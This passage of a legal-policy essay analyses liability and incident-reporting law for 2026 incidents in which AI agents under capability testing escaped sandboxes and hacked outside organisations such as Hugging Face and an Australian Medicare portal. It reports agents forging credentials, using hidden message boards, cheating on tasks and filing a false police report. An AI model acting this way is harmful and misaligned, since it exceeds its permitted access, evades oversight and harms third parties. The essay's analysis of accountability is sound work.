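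The two catch-alls affect other regulators differently. Federal securities law left state officials free to apply their own versions, so three states could challenge Celsius while the SEC had yet to sue. The swap definition gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction, so if the Third Circuit is right, the CFTC displaces state gambling regulators, even though it said in 2024 that it was not a gaming regulator. Paul Weiss' *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction* notes the judges' observation that the CFTC had not yet reviewed or prohibited any sports contract under its special power. A broad category can therefore leave a danger unaddressed by moving authority from officials who want to act to officials who don't.

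A broad category also gives a regulator little information about what is happening in the market. The CFTC heard of index participations early because stock exchanges had to apply to the SEC before trading them. Until 2000, futures exchanges likewise needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract. Congress ended that requirement in the same Act that freed credit default swaps, and futures exchanges can now certify their own products. The CFTC needed a further rule to find out who is trading event contracts, even though, on its own reading, they had been within its jurisdiction since 2010. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the rule, completed in November 2026, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures on 29 January 2027.

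## Which law applies when an AI agent breaks into someone else's systems?

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. Several former prosecutors doubted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, covered the companies running the agents, even though critics have long complained that the Act covers too much. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concludes that a person who did the same things would almost certainly face charges. The Act was hard to apply because no person had done them or told the agents to.

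### What the agents did

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models and data, to get data that would improve their scores. The attack involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). A later lawsuit alleges that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

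After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of its own hacking tests. It found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. A configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Meta blamed a similar error when one of its models hacked another company, and by late September Google had made a similar disclosure, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

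More incidents emerged in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt on a university library, entry into an Australian government healthcare database, a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote counts and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An Anthropic model made the false report during a test. A hacking law would not cover the report because it was not a break-in, though it may be the same kind of failure, in which an agent pursuing a test task takes actions that affect outsiders.

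Hackers had used AI before, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that in those cases a malicious person gave the instructions and stayed involved to some degree. Neither was true of the attack on Hugging Face.

### The mental element in the hacking law

The Act makes it a crime to enter a protected computer without authorisation, and nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected. Hugging Face had not authorised the entry. But the offences also require a state of mind, which varies by subsection. A defendant must have entered the computer intentionally, entered it meaning to defraud someone, or knowingly sent code in order to cause damage. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

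OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Anthropic says it did not know that its test environments were connected to the internet. If these accounts are true, nobody at either company had the required knowledge while the agents were inside other people's systems. Leonard Bailey, who once ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent intends something, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes.

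Some lawyers think recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, offers a way around the problem. Michael Zweiback, who led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors could use existing laws against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Cohen and colleagues point to a subsection about recklessly causing damage, and argue that a company takes a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside.

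The wording of that subsection is a serious obstacle. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage". The damage need only be reckless, but the access must be intentional. The Act also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying files may not count as damage.

In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant intended the access and only the damage was unexpected. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. He meant it to enter other people's computers but not to damage them, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In a 2021 civil case, a judge allowed a claim against Porsche, which had chosen to send a remote software update that damaged a customer's car. At Hugging Face the access itself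 was unexpected, which gives a judge a good reason to distinguish the earlier cases.

The White House has encouraged prosecutors to use the Act. In June 2026, a month before the attack, President Trump signed an executive order telling them to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally. The order applies to a criminal who directs an AI agent, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove against a company whose agent acted without instructions.

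The intent element is meant to protect people who enter a system by accident. A company that deliberately tests how well its models hack is hardly in that position, so the element's purpose protects the company less than its wording does. But courts read criminal statutes narrowly, as they did in the case of the man with the stolen aeroplane, and the company's lawyers would rely on the wording.

### Do developers know by now?

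Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know this could happen. He argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, any further break-in is at least a knowing one.

His argument is more persuasive about the risk than about the offence. Knowing that an agent might break out differs from knowing that it is entering a particular computer without permission. A haulage firm knows that some of its drivers will crash, but it does not knowingly cause each crash. Repeated incidents may show that a developer was reckless, but the Act requires more than recklessness about the entry. The incidents matter more in a civil lawsuit, where the victim may only need to show that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

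It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff knew at the time that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. The attack came to light only after July. If they knew, they could not plead ignorance about Hugging Face. Otherwise, the May attack does little to show knowledge. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The verb matters because ignoring the signs would mean that OpenAI knew about them, while missing them would mean only that it was careless.

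Making liability depend on actual knowledge would also reward companies for not looking for break-ins. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it searched its own records, so under such a rule it would be worse off than a competitor that had not searched. A rule based on what a developer should have known would avoid that problem.

### The agent as an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession.

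The analogy is to a firm whose staff break into another firm's computers in the course of their work. Courts can make an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if no manager ordered them. One common justification is that a business that benefits from other people's work, and controls how they do it, should also pay for the harm they do. This fits the Hugging Face attack quite well, because OpenAI set the task and chose the safeguards, and the agents broke in to do better at the task, much as an overzealous employee might.

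On this view, Hugging Face could recover its losses even if OpenAI had been careful. Bruce Schneier, who writes on security and technology, makes a similar argument about AI that gives customers wrong information or signs contracts. In a passage reprinted in TidBITS' *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he notes that a company is liable for errors by writers it hires, and argues that using AI should not excuse it. His rule makes the organisation that deploys the agent responsible, which in the 2026 tests was also the developer. If a customer runs the agent, the customer is responsible under this rule, but may know little about how the developer trained it.

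The employee analogy fails for criminal charges. American law can convict a company of an employee's crime, but it does so by attributing the employee's state of mind to the company. As Cohen and colleagues note, no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Replacing "agent" with "employee" adds a human mind, and so assumes the intent that prosecutors would struggle to prove. Ohm himself doubts that current law covers hacking that no person intended, so the analogy works better as an argument for changing the law than as an interpretation of it.

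### The agent as a tool

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who is responsible when an agent visits a website against its owner's wishes. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and sued under the hacking law when Perplexity did not. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that, in the judges' view, a person, not the agent, "accesses" a computer in the legal sense.

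The principle is that a tool has no purposes of its own, so whatever it does is the act of the person using it. Liability therefore depends on who used the agent and what that person intended. In Amazon's case, the obvious candidate for the user was the shopper who had told the agent to buy something on Amazon.

The analogy assumes that the user decides where the tool goes. It fails at OpenAI because the candidate for the user is whoever started the test, and that person did not choose Hugging Face as a target. If nobody chose it, there was no crime under the Act, because either nobody accessed Hugging Face's servers or an OpenAI employee accessed them unintentionally.

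Techdirt makes the tool analogy more plausible by arguing that the agents were literally following their instructions, which told them to reach a goal by any means necessary. Someone who gives a powerful tool a goal without limits is partly to blame for how the tool reaches it. But that blame is for recklessness or carelessness, so the intent element is still unmet.

California has written part of this analogy into law. Under AB 316, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, and the state's hacking law mostly covers people who act "knowingly".

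### The agent as a dangerous animal

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that AI models could be compared to tigers. Someone who keeps a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, because the keeper knew what it could do. Nelson added that he might not go so far as to call the models tigers without locks.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also uses a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, but it leads him to a stricter rule, called strict liability. A neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, and so must a neighbour who sends rubble flying by blasting with dynamite. Nelson blames the tiger's owner for leaving off the lock, which is ordinary carelessness. Under strict liability, the owner would pay even if the tiger had broken a good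 lock.

Strict liability applies to uncommon activities that can create large risks even when people are careful. Its rationale is that someone who introduces an unusual danger for his own purposes should pay for the harm it causes, since other people gain little from it and care cannot remove it. If strict liability covered AI agents, Hugging Face could claim compensation without proving intent or carelessness, though it would not send anyone to prison. A developer that could not pay for the damage from an escape would have a strong reason not to run the test.

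Whether the activity is uncommon depends on how broadly a judge describes it, as with the snail in the ginger beer. Running AI agents is now ordinary, but few companies test a new model's hacking ability with its safeguards reduced. A harder problem is that the traditional rule mainly covers injury to people and physical property, and an agent that copies data from a server may cause neither.

Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable only if he already knew the dog was dangerous, whereas a tiger's owner is presumed to know. Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents in effect applies the dog rule to AI agents. Which rule fits better depends on whether the danger is typical of the whole class or peculiar to one animal. Agents from at least four developers broke into outside systems, which suggests that the danger is typical of capable agents under this kind of test and makes the tiger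 the closer comparison.

### Laws that do not require intent

Negligence depends only on whether a developer took reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", while the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* starts from the difficulty that developers cannot fully anticipate what an autonomous system will do. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not each step towards it, and the most obvious danger of a hacking test is a break-in to someone else's systems.

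A careful developer could still escape liability. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and their reasons for reducing any safeguard, because these records can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, and yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That would happen if nobody had intended the harm and the developer had taken reasonable care.

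Weil generally favours liability as a remedy, and in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI he argues that it suits AI because many harms will be traceable to particular systems and their developers. The Anthropic break-ins only partly support his argument. They were traceable, but through Anthropic's own records, and two of the three victims would not otherwise have known about them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a catch-all power that also does not require intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could treat unauthorised hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers.

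The closest existing cases concern firms that protected their customers' data badly. Careless testing resembles careless security because both expose people who can do little to protect themselves, and strangers such as Hugging Face's users can do even less than a firm's own customers. Injury to consumers would be harder to show if the agents took only material useful for a test. The FTC also ordinarily cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It must obtain an order and then prove that the company violated it.

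Deception may be easier to prove. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Officials can compare that assurance with what happened without asking what anyone intended. But a company that made no promises about its tests could not be guilty of deception, however dangerous the tests were.

Data protection law puts duties directly on organisations that handle personal data, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone meant to misuse it. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) describes how Britain's regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), applied this in October 2026. The ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and one of its directors said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had found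 nobody in breach, but it opened a six-week call for evidence to prepare guidance and a statutory code.

Before anyone proves a loss, the ICO can at least ask what safeguards a company had, but its power depends on personal data. An agent that enters a health database clearly falls within its remit, but the same failure may fall outside it if the agent steals test answers or interferes with a machine that holds no information about people. The ICO has also acknowledged that the way companies train these models makes it technically hard to comply with the law, and it has raised the matter with the government.

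### The bills and the White House

Several bills in Congress would change the missing element or avoid it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in autumn 2026. According to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the hacking law to cover two groups:

- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
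- Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could also bring cases. Since developers test their models for hacking ability, most could hardly deny knowing that the models have it, so cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That would bring a standard close to negligence into a criminal statute, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Bailey is not sure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

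Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would treat AI developers much as the law treats the owner of a tiger. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and according to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products. This would help people harmed by a chatbot on sale, but product law generally covers things a company has sold or supplied. The model that broke into Hugging Face alongside one of OpenAI's newer systems was an internal prototype that was not for sale, so product law might not cover it.

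Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes up the comparison with human agents. According to a summary from Warner's office (2026), the bill would require an AI agent acting for a user to show the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and keep records of its actions. These duties protect the user from the agent but do not protect third parties from the agent or its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

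The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House after the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models and report incidents. Penalties would reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The power to issue these orders does not depend on liability, so officials would not need to decide whether an agent is more like an employee, a tool or a wild animal.

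None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, and he opposed the liability exemption he said AI companies were seeking. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new regulation as at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

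Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if the law already makes somebody liable. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in the law, especially for developers. Bessent's position is therefore a better argument for something like Trahan's bill than for leaving the law alone.

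Liability may also discourage testing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for liability, that companies will look and test for risks before release if they expect to pay for the harm. But the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests. If a developer pays for every accident in testing but seldom for dangers it fails to discover, it may test less. To prevent this, developers would need to be equally liable for harm done by models they release without adequate testing.

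### Who could sue, and why Hugging Face did not

Hugging Face had the most direct claim. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the hacking law can sue under it, but only if there was a violation, which raises the same problem of intent. The law also excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software. That would leave Hugging Face with state law claims, including negligence.

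In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Constantin (2026) reported the demands in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue said he would rather avoid a legal fight for now, according to the Hungarian site PCWPlus. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) explains that he saw the attack as a problem for the whole field, not as one company's failure. Some security researchers disagreed and blamed a badly configured test.

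By deciding not to sue, Delangue gave up a possible court order for the records he wanted. His decision also meant that the victim with the clearest injury would not ask a judge to choose between the analogies. Other victims could still sue, including the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, but those that had not noticed a break-in may have little loss to claim.

Advocacy groups sued instead. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, accused OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law. It asked a state court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and it seeks no damages. The group was not a victim of the attack, but says it can sue under California's unfair competition law because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". On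 12 November four more non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. They want the court to freeze the companies' models, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026).

California's Attorney General can sue without showing a loss of his own. His November suit combines unfair competition with public nuisance, a very old category for conduct that endangers the community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. He rejects the idea of rogue AI and blames OpenAI for testing models it knew were dangerous, and for doing so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His case resembles Nelson's tiger in an unlocked cage, and he does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

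## Did agencies learn of the AI break-ins before the public did?

An agency cannot decide which legal category a break-in belongs to until it learns of the break-in, which in 2026 usually depended on the company whose AI had done it. The first table below shows when each party found out, and the second shows the resulting delays. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the dates for the Medicare portal, an Australian government website with health statistics, come from emails and texts tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order. The Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

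| Break-in | It happened | The developer knew | The developer told the victim | A government knew | The public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's models, three companies | May | Late July | Date not stated | No notice reported | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents, RubyGems | May | Date not stated | Date not stated | OpenAI did not report it to the EU | After July |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 11 September | 23 September |
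| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | EU, 20 July at the earliest | 16 July |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | Date not stated | Late July | Date not stated | No notice reported | Late July |

| Break-in | From break-in to developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the victim | From break-in to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 110 to 140 days |
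| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 96 days |
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day | 6 days |

The Medicare portal break-in is the only case in which a government clearly knew before the public did. That government knew 12 days earlier, because its own website had been broken into.

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's staff detected the intruder themselves and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company publicly identified the agents as its own on 21 July. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. It could not have done so before 20 July, so the office learned whose agents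 they were at most a day before the public.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI had warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the tests.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that server. The security team opened an incident the next day, then removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the hacking tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the communication between agents. They treated it as a crash of an insecure server, which was accurate but left out the danger. By 8 July, when the rebuild finished, the agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board.

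An agency that puts a harm in the wrong category makes the same mistake. Here, the people who made it had all the records, so a regulator who received a notice about a server outage on 5 July would have had little chance of doing better.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare portal of the agency Services Australia. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

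OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past tests that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. (The prime minister dated the break-in to 18 June, the date in the United States, which is why some reports count 84 days to the email. In either time zone it was 83.)

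Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following Monday checking whether the flaw was real and confirmed it on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, Services Australia told the country's cyber security agency that day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. By then, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

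The delay created a risk even though no patient data leaked. The flaw was still there on 15 September, so anyone who found it could have used it in the 88 days after the agent did.

OpenAI's email offered a briefing and said that one of its models had found the flaw. But the email's subject was a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. Sending a report to an inbox for software flaws also puts it in a category, whose procedure is to verify the flaw and then repair it. That procedure doesn't include asking why an AI agent was attacking a government website.

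### The three state reporting laws

No American federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, but three states have passed laws that might. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report any "critical safety incident". According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), California's law, the only one in force, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The other two take effect at the beginning of 2027 and allow 72 hours.

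All three define the term in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. Catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
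3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three kinds require more actual harm than anyone suffered at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the break-in met it in July, but some of their answers look different after the fuller account OpenAI published in August.

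Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July no outsider knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI has since disclosed that the agents forged administrator credentials for its package server. That sounds deceptive, although OpenAI could reply that the forgery was a way to get access and misled nobody.

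**Subverting controls.** This part is the easiest to meet. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, and they found a way out.

**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met, since as far as they knew the test's designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could argue that it had asked its models to hack and lowered their safeguards for that purpose. The August account weakens that argument because the message board and the unauthorised internet access first appeared in May, during training runs.

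Arnold and Llerena considered **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest part. Better hacking ability raises the risk of catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass death. The opposing case is stronger than they allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The small loss at Hugging Face also proves little, since this part concerns what an event reveals about future danger.

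The duty does not apply if the developer can show that any one part of the definition is unmet. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the definition.

Google's case fits even less well. Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests, had set Google's models to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The test environment was meant to be offline, but internet access had been left on by mistake. In one case a model guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used credentials it found in a public repository. According to Google, its models stopped once they identified the companies as real. The models didn't have to deceive Google or defeat its controls, so the fourth kind of incident doesn't cover them.

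Still, the three companies, like Hugging Face, had a stranger's AI inside their systems. That danger doesn't depend on whether the model deceived its own developer, just as a swap seller's ability to pay didn't depend on proof of loss. The definition seems designed for a model that turns against its developer, but most of the victims in 2026 were third parties.

### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The term covers incidents that lead to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside all of these categories.

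Nobody was hurt, and a site that hosts AI models is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. It is also doubtful that the attack caused "serious harm" to property, since the phrase suggests something worse than the repairs Hugging Face had to make to its systems. The best argument concerns fundamental rights. The agents took a limited amount of private data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the attack might qualify if any of the data concerned identifiable people.

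The Commission has tried to settle the question with guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Under that guidance, the Hugging Face break-in clearly counts as a serious incident, because the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. But the guidance isn't binding, so a developer that disagreed could rely on the text of the Act.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, although it was uncertain whether it had to. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. No other AI-specific reporting regime has led to an official inquiry into a break-in.

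OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack in May. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has acknowledged this and has said that the Act required a report. If so, the Commission reads the duty more broadly than the text clearly supports. Without a report, the office lost the chance to ask about OpenAI's agents two months before they reached Hugging Face.

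It is also unclear what the AI Office can do about a model that was never on sale. Since August, the office has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, so it is hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission replies that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That argument supports enforcing the duty to manage risks better than it supports ordering a recall. OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype that drove the attack, so there was nothing to withdraw.

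Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a more general difficulty, which is that a developer can always answer that it has shut one model down and moved to another. He thinks regulators should ask which powers would let them prevent the next incident, and suggests that they might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

### Needing the answer before asking the question

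Deciding whether the fourth kind of critical safety incident has occurred requires knowing what the agents tried to conceal, how hard the closed environment was to escape and how strongly the task pushed them to cheat. That information is in the developer's logs. Officials would normally get it from an incident report, but these laws require the developer to report only if the information shows that such an incident occurred. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting exists to produce this information, so the law should not require anyone to have it first.

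The deadlines make the problem worse. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a report under California's law would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, after more than a month of work with outside investigators. It therefore had to decide whether the reporting duty applied about three weeks before it had all the relevant facts.

Officials are unlikely to challenge a developer's decision not to report an incident, because they don't know about it. According to Arnold and Llerena, a developer that does report need give little more than the date and a short summary. That would rarely be enough for an official to check whether the developer had understood what happened.

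Derivatives regulators faced a similar problem after Congress stopped the CFTC's inquiry in 1998, because they had no trade reports to use as evidence that they needed them. But at least some derivatives losses appeared in company accounts. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so a report from Anthropic was probably the only way anyone else would have found out about those break-ins.

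### The case for a narrow duty

One argument for narrow reporting duties is that engineers who are writing a report are not containing the incident, and an early report may be wrong. Arnold and Llerena accept part of this. They would let developers send a bare notice first and a full account later, and would require a fast response only for the few most severe events. The argument is a weak defense of the present state laws, because sparing engineers a form that takes an hour to complete doesn't justify a threshold of 50 casualties.

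A better reason is that if every attempt to get around a restriction were reportable, the few that mattered would be hard to find. AI models misbehave constantly in tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs. Agencies can be slow to read even one message, as when Services Australia took a day and a half to open an email about its own website.

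This is a good objection to a duty to report all deception or all loss of control, but a weaker one to a duty to report unauthorised entry into someone else's systems. The developers' searches found relatively few such entries: the Hugging Face attack and accounts on four other services, a handful of Australian government sites, and three organisations each for Anthropic and Google.

The most serious objection is that reporting duties, like liability, may discourage companies from testing and from searching their records. No reporting law clearly required the searches that Anthropic and OpenAI made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty covers only what a risk assessment uncovers, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have an incentive to assess badly. A narrow duty doesn't remove that incentive, because a developer that looks hard enough may still find something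 reportable, and it has the most reason to avoid the worst findings.

### What the companies disclosed without a clear duty

OpenAI's conduct after 20 July is good evidence that companies will disclose incidents without a law forcing them to. It named itself within a day of making the connection. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the owners. It published its main findings on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Together these gave the public far more information than a report under California's law would have given officials.

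In July, OpenAI published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack almost at once, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI was slower to disclose the Australian break-ins, which nobody outside the company had noticed. It said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days after the prime minister had made the matter public.

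Its accounts also had gaps. The late-May sightings of agents on the internet became public only in August. Even then, some things remained undisclosed, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses its own threshold for reporting. OpenAI told Australia about three of the four government bodies involved. It left out the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because, as Smalley and Greig report, the activity there "seemed consistent with public access". But according to Information Age, the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute before it moved on to Medicare. A regulator interested in agents' attempts as well as their successes would have wanted to know about this.

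Anthropic is the strongest example in favour of voluntary disclosure. It searched its records without waiting for a victim to complain and published what it found before the end of July. It did not name the three organisations, so officials could not tell from the announcement whether any were in their jurisdiction.

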